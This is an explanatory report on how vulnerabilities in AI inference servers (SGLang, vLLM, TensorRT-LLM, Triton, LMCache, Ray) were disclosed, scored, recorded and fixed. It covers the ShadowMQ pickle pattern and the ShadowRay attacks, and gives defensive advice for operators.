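The silence also meant that nobody from the project checked CERT/CC's note, which differs from the finder's account. CERT/CC wrote that all three flaws require image and video generation. Antiproof says CVE-2026-7304 instead requires the operator to have allowed custom logit processors, code that adjusts the model's choice of next word. Antiproof is probably right, because it traces the flaw to a version from January 2025, ten months before SGLang gained image and video generation. Someone running a text-only server could read CERT/CC's summary and wrongly conclude that none of the flaws applied to them.

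CERT/CC and Antiproof also disagree about the default setting for the internal connection behind CVE-2026-7301. According to CERT/CC, the connection is open to the whole network by default. Antiproof found that the code restricts it to the local machine, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide opens it to the network. Operators who copied those examples therefore have an open connection whichever account is right.

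### What CERT/CC can do without the maintainers

A coordinator can't release a new version of someone else's software, but it can take most of the other steps in handling a flaw. Orca Security's timeline of the March case shows that CERT/CC tried nearly all of them.

Orca reported the flaws on 4 February to SGLang, through GitHub's private form, and to CERT/CC. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February and invited the project to join. The next day, CERT/CC set a publication date of 26 March, 45 days after it opened the case. Such a deadline protects operators when a project never answers, because otherwise the finder could wait indefinitely while attackers found the same flaw. CERT/CC wrote to the maintainers directly on 17 February and got no reply. On 23 February it assigned CVE numbers itself and planned to ask CISA for help reaching the project.

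CERT/CC researcher Christopher Cullen then wrote a patch for CVE-2026-3059, a flaw in the broker that passes messages between parts of the server. The patch made the broker listen only to the local machine, which would have stopped remote attacks. It also replaced pickle with msgpack, a format that stores data without instructions, but returned to pickle for any message it couldn't read. Orca pointed out that an attacker could use that fallback, so most of the patch's protection came from limiting the broker to the local machine. CERT/CC submitted the patch through GitHub on 3 March, and the maintainers didn't answer that either.

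Orca and CERT/CC published the flaw two weeks before the agreed date of 26 March. Orca's post appeared on 11 March, according to Antiproof, and CERT/CC's note followed the next day. Neither gives a reason for publishing early. Antiproof had reported the same broker flaw to the maintainers on 10 March, so at least two groups outside the project already knew of it. Waiting until 26 March would therefore have offered less protection than CERT/CC had expected in February.

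Records produced this way are less complete than a maintainer's own. For the April flaw, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) shows that CERT/CC entered the affected version as "0.59", presumably a slip for 0.5.9. The machine-readable file for CERT/CC's 30 July note has an empty product list. CERT/CC explains in the file that its notes identify vendors and not specific products, so a scanner has to get version numbers from another source. An operator who follows the March record back to the project may not find SGLang's own advisory. GCVE's copy of the record carries the label "Broken Link" on the link to it, most likely because the maintainers never published the private draft that Orca had submitted.

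### What an operator can do without a patch

Operators first need to find out whether the vulnerable feature is on, and often it isn't. Orca notes that the two network flaws from March don't affect ordinary text-only servers, and one of the July flaws requires the operator to have set the variable `DUMPER_SERVER_PORT`, which opens a debugging tool. An engineer can check the start command and environment settings in a few minutes.

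If the feature is on, the standard advice is to block untrusted networks from reaching the server. Secualive.jp's copy of a Japanese alert of 26 May, *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* (2026), repeats this advice. How well it works depends on where the flaw is.

Blocking outside network access works well for the connections that SGLang's own processes use to exchange messages, because customers never need them. For example, the broker from the March note listens on its own port, one above the server's public port, so an operator can close it to outsiders. The same approach works for CVE-2026-7301 and, in most setups, for CVE-2026-14890, although a server spread across several machines still needs those machines to reach each other.

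Restricting network access works badly for flaws in the public interface, because attackers use the same address as customers. A company that sells access to a model can't shut out the internet, but it can put a proxy in front of the server that forwards only requests for the functions its customers use, in line with CERT/CC's July advice to disable the rest. The proxy doesn't help with CVE-2026-7304, which an attacker reaches through text generation itself. Operators can avoid that flaw by leaving custom logit processors off, but according to Antiproof, SGLang's documentation recommends them for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

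Network rules do even less against the April flaw, because the attack arrives inside a model file that the operator downloads. It runs when anyone asks the server to rerank documents (sort them by relevance). Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* suggests restricting access to reranking, but a trusted customer's request would also trigger the attack. Loading only models from known publishers is better protection. CERT/CC recommended replacing the component that processes the model's chat template with a sandboxed one, which is sound advice for a developer but little help to someone who runs a ready-made container image.

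The July notes list two settings that operators can change. One is `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, which CERT/CC advises setting to "false" in the source file `environ.py`. Operators have to repeat this edit after each upgrade, because the new version replaces the file. The name looks like that of an environment variable, which would be easier to set and keep, but the notes mention only the edit.

The risk also depends on which API keys the operator sets. If the operator sets no key, an attacker can copy the model's weights (CVE-2026-15978). With only an administrator's key set, the server gives its API keys to anyone who requests its status (CVE-2026-15977). Going by CERT/CC's wording, setting both an ordinary key and an administrator's key avoids both problems.

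All of these measures need upkeep, whereas an operator who installs a patch can close the ticket. If an operator closes a port, for example, somebody has to make sure it stays closed when a colleague moves the server or copies an old configuration, and has to keep checking for a release that fixes the flaw.

### What the maintainers fixed, and what they put off

SGLang's maintainers fixed several of these flaws, usually soon after publication. The April note came out on the 20th. According to Wiz, the project accepted a fix on the 29th that used the sandboxed component CERT/CC had recommended, and version 0.5.11 followed on 5 May. The Hacker News pointed out that vLLM had fixed the same kind of flaw in late 2025. The vLLM flaw scored 6.5 on CVSS, while SGLang's scored 9.8.

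The discussion of the March flaws is the best available account of the project's approach to security. On 19 March, a week after CERT/CC's note, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) proposed fixing all three by replacing the ordinary pickle loader with SafeUnpickler. SGLang already had SafeUnpickler, which checks incoming objects against lists of permitted and forbidden code.

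One maintainer asked how this would affect performance. The contributor measured an extra 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which the maintainer accepted as negligible. The maintainer also doubted that the flaws were as severe as described in the CVE records, since inference servers usually run on private, protected networks.

A second reviewer, kpham-sgl, objected that attackers would always find a way around the lists, and supported this with an example written by Anthropic's model Claude. The reviewer said extending the lists would become "a game of cat and mouse" and wanted either msgpack or a secret key that the server's processes could use to sign their messages. The contributor agreed and cut the change back to fix only the flaw in the crash-replay script, the least serious of the three. Fixes for the two network flaws, both rated 9.8, would come separately.

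The project accepted the smaller change on 27 March and released 0.5.10 on 5 April. Two days later CERT/CC revised its note to say that 0.5.10 fixes all three flaws. The note links only to the 27 March change, which left the two network flaws for later, so the fixes for those were presumably added in the nine days before the release.

Kpham-sgl's warning about SafeUnpickler proved correct. CERT/CC's note of 30 July includes CVE-2026-15969, which lets an attacker bypass SafeUnpickler's incomplete list of forbidden code and run commands on the server. The affected feature, which loads small add-ons to a model, wasn't part of the March repair. But the reviewer's warning had been public for four months, and anyone looking for flaws in SGLang could have read it.

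In CERT/CC's note of 16 July, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), Cullen credits the maintainers with "strides" on pickle and with beginning to move the code to msgpack, which is the better repair. In the versions available that month, however, `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` was still on by default, so operators who upgraded without changing that setting kept using pickle.

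### Did SGLang fix the July flaws?

Several sources suggest that SGLang did release a patch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15971*, an AI-generated page, reports that a patch for the debugging tool came out on 30 July and advises operators to upgrade past version 0.5.15. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969*, from a company that sells patching software, also describes an update that fixes the flaws.

CERT/CC wrote the same day, 30 July, that no patches were available. SGLang had released 0.5.16 five days earlier, so the statement should cover that version too. The confusion over whether 0.5.16 is fixed probably comes from the version ranges. OSV's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists 0.5.15 as the last affected version without naming a fixed one, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15971* (2026) also ends its range there. As with some of the vLLM records, 0.5.15 may only be the newest version the finder tested. A program or a hurried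 reader can easily take "last affected 0.5.15" to mean "fixed in 0.5.16".

Judging by the October record, SGLang probably did not fix the debugging tool in July. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), an outsider can run code through that tool in every version from 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 if the operator has set `DUMPER_SERVER_PORT`. July's CVE-2026-15971 involves the same component, setting and kind of sandbox escape. They are very probably one flaw with two numbers, the second of which came from VulnCheck, which also issued the numbers for llama.cpp. Alternatively, SGLang may have made a partial fix that somebody then bypassed. Either way, operators who upgraded to 0.5.16 on Wiz's advice and left the debugging port open were still exposed in October.

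SGLang released six versions between the July note and the October record, the last on the day the record appeared. Version 0.5.23 followed on 30 October. It falls outside the record's range only because it didn't exist yet, which isn't evidence of a fix. Until the project names a fixed version, the safe course is to leave the debugging port unset.

CERT/CC's list has 15 notes between 7 August and 16 September, and none is about SGLang. This is not very reassuring, because the status of the July flaws is unclear.

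### Why nobody answered

The maintainers gave CERT/CC no statement, so any explanation rests on indirect evidence. Workload is one plausible cause. In late May, the project index ecosyste.ms listed 3,488 open issues for SGLang on GitHub, a count that includes proposed code changes. The maintainers also receive security reports, some of which are duplicates. Orca and Antiproof reported the same broker flaw five weeks apart, and someone at SGLang would have had to read both reports to notice the overlap.

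AI is adding to the load on open-source projects generally. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of a public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Some of the rest may be recent reports that maintainers will get to, and the ledger isn't evidence of how well SGLang in particular is keeping up. But finding flaws has become much easier, while checking a report and releasing a safe fix still take a maintainer's time.

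Workload doesn't explain everything, because SGLang is actively developed and has substantial funding behind it. The project releases a new version about every two weeks. Doolpa's *RadixArk Raises $100M Seed to Grow SGLang Inference Engine* reports that RadixArk, the company built around SGLang, launched on 5 May with $100 million from investors, including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Thirteen days later, CERT/CC published the May flaws with no patch available. The project also offers its long-term contributors sponsored AI coding tools, which should help it produce code faster.

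A more convincing explanation is that nobody had the job of reading private reports. When zwang86 proposed a fix in public, another contributor replied within a day, and the project accepted a version of it within eight days. Orca's private report about the same flaws had been pending since 4 February. Orca noticed that different teams maintain the affected components, so a report about several of them may have no obvious owner. SGLang's page on the Python package registry lists an email address for enterprise customers and sponsors but no security contact, whereas vLLM names the four people who handle its reports.

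After SGLang accepted the March fix, CERT/CC's coordinator thanked everyone in the public discussion and asked whether someone from the project could join CERT/CC's platform for future cases. The three notes that followed in May and July all record the same lack of response.

The maintainers may also have thought, with some justification, that the reports were less urgent than the finders did. A score of 9.8 is based on the assumption that the vulnerable feature is on and that an attacker can reach it, and many servers meet neither condition. Orca knew of no attacks using the March flaws when it published, and Wiz puts the chance of someone exploiting the April flaw within 30 days at under 1%. But a private network protects a server only if the operator sets one up, and the project's own guide tells operators to open the server to every network the machine is on. Even behind a firewall, an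 attacker who gets into one machine can often reach the others. Maintainers who considered the reports exaggerated could also have replied to say so, and CERT/CC could have included that in its notes.

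## ShadowMQ: one copied mistake in several serving systems

Part of SGLang's problem with pickle came from vLLM code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a flaw it had found in six AI serving systems. SGLang's vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ. The systems' maintainers responded very differently to nearly the same mistake.

### A convenient function

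A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that have to exchange data quickly. ZeroMQ is a library for passing messages between processes. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and immediately rebuilds it with pickle, which lets the sender run code on the receiving machine. This is dangerous when the socket that receives messages accepts network connections without checking who is connecting, but it does little harm if only the server's own processes can send messages.

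The research behind *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) began in 2024, when Oligo found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project, also had the flaw.

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, because the file names its source. Lumelsky also reports that Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but identifies no copied file at Meta, NVIDIA or Microsoft. Developers there may have chosen the same convenient function on their own. Lumelsky says the function's documentation gives little warning of the danger. AI coding tools also tend to repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe. Tracking borrowed files could help a project catch copied flaws, but not those its developers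 wrote themselves.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which it judged to belong to production inference servers. The count is a poor estimate of how many servers are vulnerable, because Oligo searched for the greeting that every ZeroMQ socket sends. That greeting doesn't show whether the program uses pickle, and plenty of software unrelated to AI uses ZeroMQ. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

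### How the maintainers responded

| System | Identifier | Response | CVSS score | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: JSON instead of pickle | 6.3 or 9.3 | Yes |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | 29 April 2025: signed messages | 8.8 | Yes |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 6 May 2025: advice to use a secure network | 8.0 | No, but the affected engine was off by default |
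| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: msgpack instead of pickle | None in Oligo's account | Yes |
| SGLang | None by November 2025 | Incomplete fixes | None | Partly |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None by November 2025 | None | None | Not by November 2025 |

Oligo's timeline doesn't include the dates of its reports, so outsiders can't work out how long each maintainer took to respond.

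Meta gave its flaw a severity score of 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3, according to BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution*. An operator who patches only flaws scoring 7 or more would have patched this one based on Snyk's score but not on Meta's.

Meta and Modular made the more complete repair, because neither JSON nor msgpack holds instructions. NVIDIA added a check called HMAC, in which the sender uses a secret key to compute a code for each message and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but if the receiver still uses pickle, an attacker who takes over one machine and finds the key can run code on the others. TensorRT-LLM had other flaws of this kind elsewhere. Corgea's *CVE-2025-33255 CVE-2026-24142 NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM deserialization* covers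 two later ones and links to a change in which NVIDIA replaced pickle in another part of the program.

Lumelsky counts vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw, because a new engine, V1, had replaced the vulnerable V0 as the default. But the maintainers wrote in their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), that they "decided not to fix this issue" because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the flaw affected only models spread across several machines, and a fix would have required invasive changes. They advised anyone still using that setup to keep it on a secure network.

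The decision was defensible, and the maintainers announced it openly. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the official record, repeats it. But an operator who had deliberately kept V0 had to notice that upgrading to one of the next few versions would not help. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version, presumably because the V0 code had been removed by then. Positive Technologies' *Zeromq · Zeromq · CVE-2025-30165* ends the affected range at 0.8.5.post1, so someone running V0 in version 0.9 could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

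SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but their fixes were incomplete. Four months after Oligo's article, CERT/CC published a note on new pickle flaws in SGLang. CERT/CC received no acknowledgment from the maintainers in 2026.

Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable when Lumelsky wrote, and there seems to have been no public announcement of a fix since. It is a research framework, so few companies are likely to run it in production, but developers of other systems sometimes copy research code and could spread the flaw that way.

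### What a separate record for each product leaves out

CVE records work fairly well when several products include the same component. For example, Chainguard, which sells security-hardened container images, lists the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-54234 against one of its packages for LMCache, a caching program often used with vLLM. Chainguard's advisory, *CGA-g9r2-38f7-5w2r*, names vLLM as the affected component, so a customer who has never installed vLLM separately can still learn about the flaw.

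SGLang's developers adapted a file from vLLM, but a scanner that lists installed packages would show only SGLang, not where the file came from. The description in NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* covers only vLLM. SGLang had no record of its own for the flaw, so tools that rely on CVE records did not alert its operators.

This left SGLang's operators worse off than if nobody had published anything. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025), vLLM's advisory appeared on 6 May 2025 with links to the vulnerable lines of code. Anyone could then have searched GitHub for similar code in other projects. Oligo's article came out 191 days later. Nobody has reported attacks on SGLang during that time, but an attacker could have learned of the flaw from vLLM's advisory, which SGLang's operators had no reason to read.

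The CWE number, which classifies the type of programming mistake, is the one label in these records that might connect them. NVIDIA's record has CWE-502, for unsafe deserialization, but so do records for much unrelated software. LMCache's record for a similar flaw has CWE-306, for missing authentication, so a search for CWE-502 would miss it. Positive Technologies files vLLM's flaw under the product name ZeroMQ, even though ZeroMQ delivers the message as it should, and an operator searching for vLLM may not look there.

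News coverage can make the connection that is missing from the databases, provided the reporter gets the names right. Daily Security Review's *Critical Remote Code Execution Flaws Found in AI Inference Engines* lists Meta's TorchServe, NVIDIA's Triton and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime among the vulnerable systems. Oligo had instead named Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve. Triton operators who relied on this article would have looked for a patch that didn't exist, and TensorRT-LLM operators might not have realized they needed one.

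Fixing one instance of the mistake doesn't remove the others, even within one project. vLLM published three advisories about ZeroMQ and pickle in seven weeks. The first two concerned its connection to Mooncake, a system that moves cached data between machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), from 19 March, has a severity score of 9.0, and OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), from 29 April, has the maximum score of 10. The third advisory, on the flaw Oligo reported, came a week later.

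An engineer can look for the pattern by searching the installed code for `recv_pyobj()` and pickle's own loading functions. This takes some skill and will also turn up harmless uses, but it works for projects that have no CVE record.

### NVIDIA's bulletins, and what others made of them

NVIDIA has a product-security team, publishes its own bulletins and assigns its own CVE numbers. GCVE (2025) counts 336 CVE records from NVIDIA in 180 days and scores their quality at 65 out of 100.

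NVIDIA published its notice about TensorRT-LLM on 29 April 2025, and the CVE record followed two days later, on 1 May, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). The record lists every version before 0.18.2 as affected (GCVE, 2025), so operators could tell that they needed version 0.18.2 or later.

The warning deteriorated as other organizations passed it on:

- The UAE's Cyber Security Council issued a notice on 30 April, only a day after the bulletin. UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) correctly names the product and describes the flaw as high-severity, but swaps two digits in the identifier, giving CVE-2025-23245 instead of CVE-2025-23254.
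- Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025043008* (2025), from the same day, has no CVE number at all and rates the severity as low.
- Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18651 · Nvidia · Nvidia Tensorrt-Llm* (2025) leaves out the affected versions and states that there is no information about a fixed version. Its last update was on 8 April 2026, nearly a year after NVIDIA released the fix.

Oligo's article also seems to have the score wrong. Lumelsky writes that NVD rated the flaw 9.3, but the only score in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-23254* is 8.8, which came with NVIDIA's record. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) shows that NVD had deferred its own analysis. NVIDIA scored the flaw on the assumption that the attacker already has local access to the machine, whereas Oligo described a socket open to the network. A flaw that can be exploited over the network would be more serious, and an operator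 who read only NVIDIA's description might not think to check the firewall.

NVIDIA also makes Triton Inference Server, which runs models from many AI frameworks. The flaws that Wiz found there in 2025 show how long NVIDIA's process takes, though they don't involve ZeroMQ or pickle. As with vLLM's video flaw, the attack began with an error message that revealed too much, in this case the name of a private area of memory. Triton lets customers share memory with the server to speed up requests, but it didn't check that the area a customer named was theirs. An attacker could use this to read and change the server's internal data, and potentially take over the server without an account.

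According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, NVIDIA acknowledged the report the day after receiving it. On 4 August, NVIDIA published a bulletin, three CVE numbers and the fixed version, 25.07. Wiz published its article the same day but withheld the details of the final step. The CVE record for the main flaw, CVE-2025-23319, was published two days later with a score of 8.1.

The Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, gives dates for two other Triton flaws:

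| Triton flaw | Report to NVIDIA | Public disclosure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server takeover (Wiz) | 15 May 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 81 |
| Memory leak, from the Pwn2Own hacking contest | 8 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43 |
| Crash | 19 September 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 138 |

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes the memory leak. It links to the same NVIDIA bulletin as the flaws Wiz reported, so the fix was probably available 16 days before the disclosure. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes the crash, which took well over 90 days to become public, though NVIDIA may have fixed it sooner.

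Some fixes in the August bulletin were older than the bulletin. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* lists 17 flaws, eight of which affected only versions before 25.05 or 25.06. Triton's version numbers give the year and month of release, so NVIDIA had apparently fixed those eight one to three months before it announced them. Operators who update only after a security notice had to wait until August.

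### The same flaw in newer systems

Reports of the mistake continued after Oligo's article. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) recorded an open ZeroMQ socket that unpickles the data it receives in versions up to 0.5.3 of KTransformers, a program for running large models on limited hardware. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described what looks like the same socket in versions up to 0.6.3. Operators who had moved to 0.6 because of the April record were quite possibly still exposed.

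LMDeploy also had the flaw. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a use of `recv_pyobj()`, the function Oligo had found in Llama Stack two years earlier. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after pickle had rebuilt it, when any hidden code would already have run. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.16.0.

The most recent case is LMCache, which manages the KV cache, the store of intermediate results, for vLLM and similar servers. It can run as a separate server that vLLM's processes reach through ZeroMQ. Yuval Moravchick of JFrog found that this server used pickle to rebuild one type of message without checking who had sent it. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that JFrog published the flaw as CVE-2026-105192 on 7 October 2026,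 with a score of 9.8 and no fix available. LMCache's maintainers had not published an advisory. The first affected version, 0.3.9, dates from October 2025, a month before Oligo's article, and nobody has shown that LMCache copied the code.

By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine, but the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, opens it to every network the machine is on. SGLang's installation guide did much the same with its servers. LMCache's official container images also ran the program as root. JFrog advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted network.

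Updating vLLM didn't solve the problem. Version 0.30.0, released on 22 September, fixed a different flaw, CVE-2026-105756, which let a single request crash vLLM when it used LMCache in this mode. An operator who had just installed this update could easily have assumed that the connection between the two programs was now safe.

A GitHub advisory published on 16 October, nine days after JFrog's announcement, named 0.5.6 as the fixed version of LMCache, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The release candidates for 0.5.6 still had the flaw on 7 October. The final version replaces pickle with a restricted form of msgpack, limits the example configurations to the local machine and no longer runs the containers as root. It also changes the message format, so operators should probably update the cache server and everything that connects to it at the same time.

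Version 0.5.6 may not fix all the reported flaws in LMCache. On 6 October, a GitHub user publicly posted six more reports about LMCache, several about services that required no password. Four more CVE numbers appeared the next day, less than six hours after JFrog's, and probably cover some of those reports. The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-107204, scores 9.3 and lets an outsider run commands on the server. vuln.today's *Lmcache* marks JFrog's flaw as patched but shows no patch for these four, and says they affect versions "through 0.5.5".

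The Hacker News reports that version 0.5.6 restricts one of the services, an administration server, to the local machine. That should reduce the danger from at least one of the four flaws, but the records don't show whether 0.5.6 fixes the other three. Until they show that it does, operators who have installed it should still keep LMCache's management ports off untrusted networks.

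## Ray and llama.cpp: disagreement over whether an open interface is a vulnerability

Both sides of the Ray dispute agree on what the software does, unlike in the vLLM dispute, where the question is whether the server mixes up its users' data. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, including model serving, across a cluster of machines. Its job interface runs programs sent to it over the network. Until November 2025, Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach the port could run a program. Several security companies call this a critical vulnerability, but Ray's maker, Anyscale, says it is how Ray is meant to work.

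### Anyscale's case

The security company Bishop Fox found the open interface in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. It was one of five Ray flaws that Bishop Fox and two other finders reported that year. MITRE, which assigns CVE numbers when no better-placed body does, published the flaw's CVE record on 28 November.

Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed the other four, but it considered the missing login neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is meant to run the code users send it, so Anyscale argued that the protection has to sit outside the cluster, in a firewall or a private network, and that anyone the operator lets through is allowed to run code. By the same reasoning, it called the other four "bugs" and not vulnerabilities. One of them let a person run code through Ray's dashboard with a malformed web address, but anyone who could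 send that address could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job.

Anyscale had considered adding a login but decided against it because it feared users would trust the login too much and neglect network security. The company conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised a login in a future release, which came almost two years later.

### What a disputed record is

A CVE record is tagged "disputed" when someone formally contests its content or the existence of the vulnerability. The record stays public, with a note giving the reason for the dispute. The tag doesn't indicate who is right. In MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the note gives Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because the documentation restricts Ray to "a strictly controlled network environment".

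The software's maker or a third party with a valid argument can start a dispute. Under the original procedure (CVE Program, 2022), the objector sends written reasons to the numbering authority that issued the record. The authority has three working days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. Either decision can be appealed, and the Council of Roots makes the final decision. If the objection is valid but the authority won't change the record, a numbering authority of last resort adds the tag. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a second version of the procedure, in force since 2 July 2025.

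CVE records are rarely disputed. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Program's board, counted 120 disputed records among 40,480 with a 2025 number, or about 0.3%. Numbering authorities had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. For 2024, 82 had been withdrawn and 105 were still tagged as disputed.

### What operators' tools showed

Oligo Security, which later reported ShadowMQ, argued in March 2024 that many scanners ignore disputed records, so operators never hear of the flaw. It didn't name any such scanner, but it found that Google's OSV database had no entry for the flaw and asked the maintainers why.

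Other databases were slow too. An automatic import opened Red Hat's tracking ticket, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), on 7 August 2025, more than 20 months after the CVE record. OSV has since added the flaw and flags it as disputed. Its entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), also lists the alias PYSEC-2026-517, which suggests that the Python community's database had no entry until 2026.

The databases also differ on which versions are affected. MITRE's description names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* covers every version up to 2.49.2 and lists no solution. A scanner that looks for MITRE's two versions would not flag a cluster running Ray 2.10 on the open internet. A scanner using GitLab's range would raise a 9.8 alert for a cluster behind a well-maintained firewall, and no upgrade within that range would clear it. The risk depends on whether strangers can reach the port, which can't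 be determined from the version number.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to the attacks on Ray. In March 2024 it reported a headline figure of thousands of compromised servers and, later in the same report, hundreds of compromised clusters. The two figures are compatible because each cluster is made up of many machines. Most of the clusters had cryptocurrency miners or connections that gave an attacker remote control.

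The oldest such connection Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, 84 days before the CVE record, so no alert based on the record could have helped that victim, with or without the tag. The first miner Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024.

The evidence of theft is weaker than the evidence of mining. Oligo saw that attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled versions of stored passwords. Database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe were also exposed on the machines, but Oligo doesn't show that anyone used them. Oligo valued the machines and computing power at almost a billion dollars. At the highest cloud price it quotes, $858,480 a year, that would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, so the figure reflects the cost of renting the hardware, not the victims' losses.

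An Anyscale spokesperson told TechTarget that no customer had reported related malicious activity. That is weak evidence against Oligo's account, because Anyscale's hosted service already had a login and the attacks were on people who ran the free software themselves.

The second campaign was larger and more automated. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who used each captured cluster to find and infect others. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the attackers were working from GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines. A server elsewhere gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

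Lumelsky and Elbaz give no total for the clusters captured. They count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand, but elsewhere they give the figure as 200,000. Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz give September 2024 only as a possible start date.

By then OSV and the NVD both listed the flaw, so a missing database entry can't be the whole reason so many clusters were open. Nobody has shown how many of the victims would have acted on an alert.

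The official record barely reflects the attacks. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, dates the start of the campaign to September 2023. In the CVE record, CISA's assessment of 29 March 2024 still lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that attack code is public but CISA knew of no attacks.

### A login that was off, then on

Anyscale first responded to ShadowRay by publishing a checking tool in March 2024. A script on the cluster sends a request to an Anyscale server, which tries to connect to Ray's ports from outside. Anyscale acknowledged that the tool can miss a port that a firewall forwards under another number, and that a warning doesn't prove that the service answering on the port is Ray.

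On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025) announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray could now require a token, a shared secret, with every request. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, called this a missing layer in Ray's security. Saglam also described the feature as "opt-out", which would mean on by default, but it was off by default in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November.

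The next day, VulnCheck published a new CVE record for that default, CVE-2025-34351, and scored it 9.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck withdrew the record less than a week later, on 2 December, at MITRE's request, because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A week after that, VulnCheck added that the record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The second reason is better, because if Anyscale's security model were enough to rule out a vulnerability, the 2023 record should have been withdrawn too.

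Anyscale did accept a different Ray flaw that month. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page use a developer's own browser to submit jobs to a copy of Ray on the same laptop. Version 2.52.0 fixed it, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026. (One news report, Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, has Ray in the headline but attributes the flaw to an unrelated product, Progress LoadMaster, in the text.)

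This flaw undercuts Anyscale's 2023 position. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop and closed it to the network had followed the documentation but was still exposed. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, recommends the token as "a direct and effective control" against this kind of attack because a malicious page cannot read or guess it.

Anyscale is now changing the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for clusters that a script starts on a single machine. If an operator starts the main node by hand without a token, 2.59 prints a warning and runs without authentication. From 2.61, Ray will not start in that case unless the operator explicitly turns authentication off. Ray still sends the token unencrypted over ordinary HTTP connections, and according to its security guidance, the token is no substitute for a controlled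 network.

The CVE record is out of date. MITRE last changed it in December 2025. It is still marked as disputed, and its note still describes the token as something customers "can choose" to use.

### Should there be a record at all?

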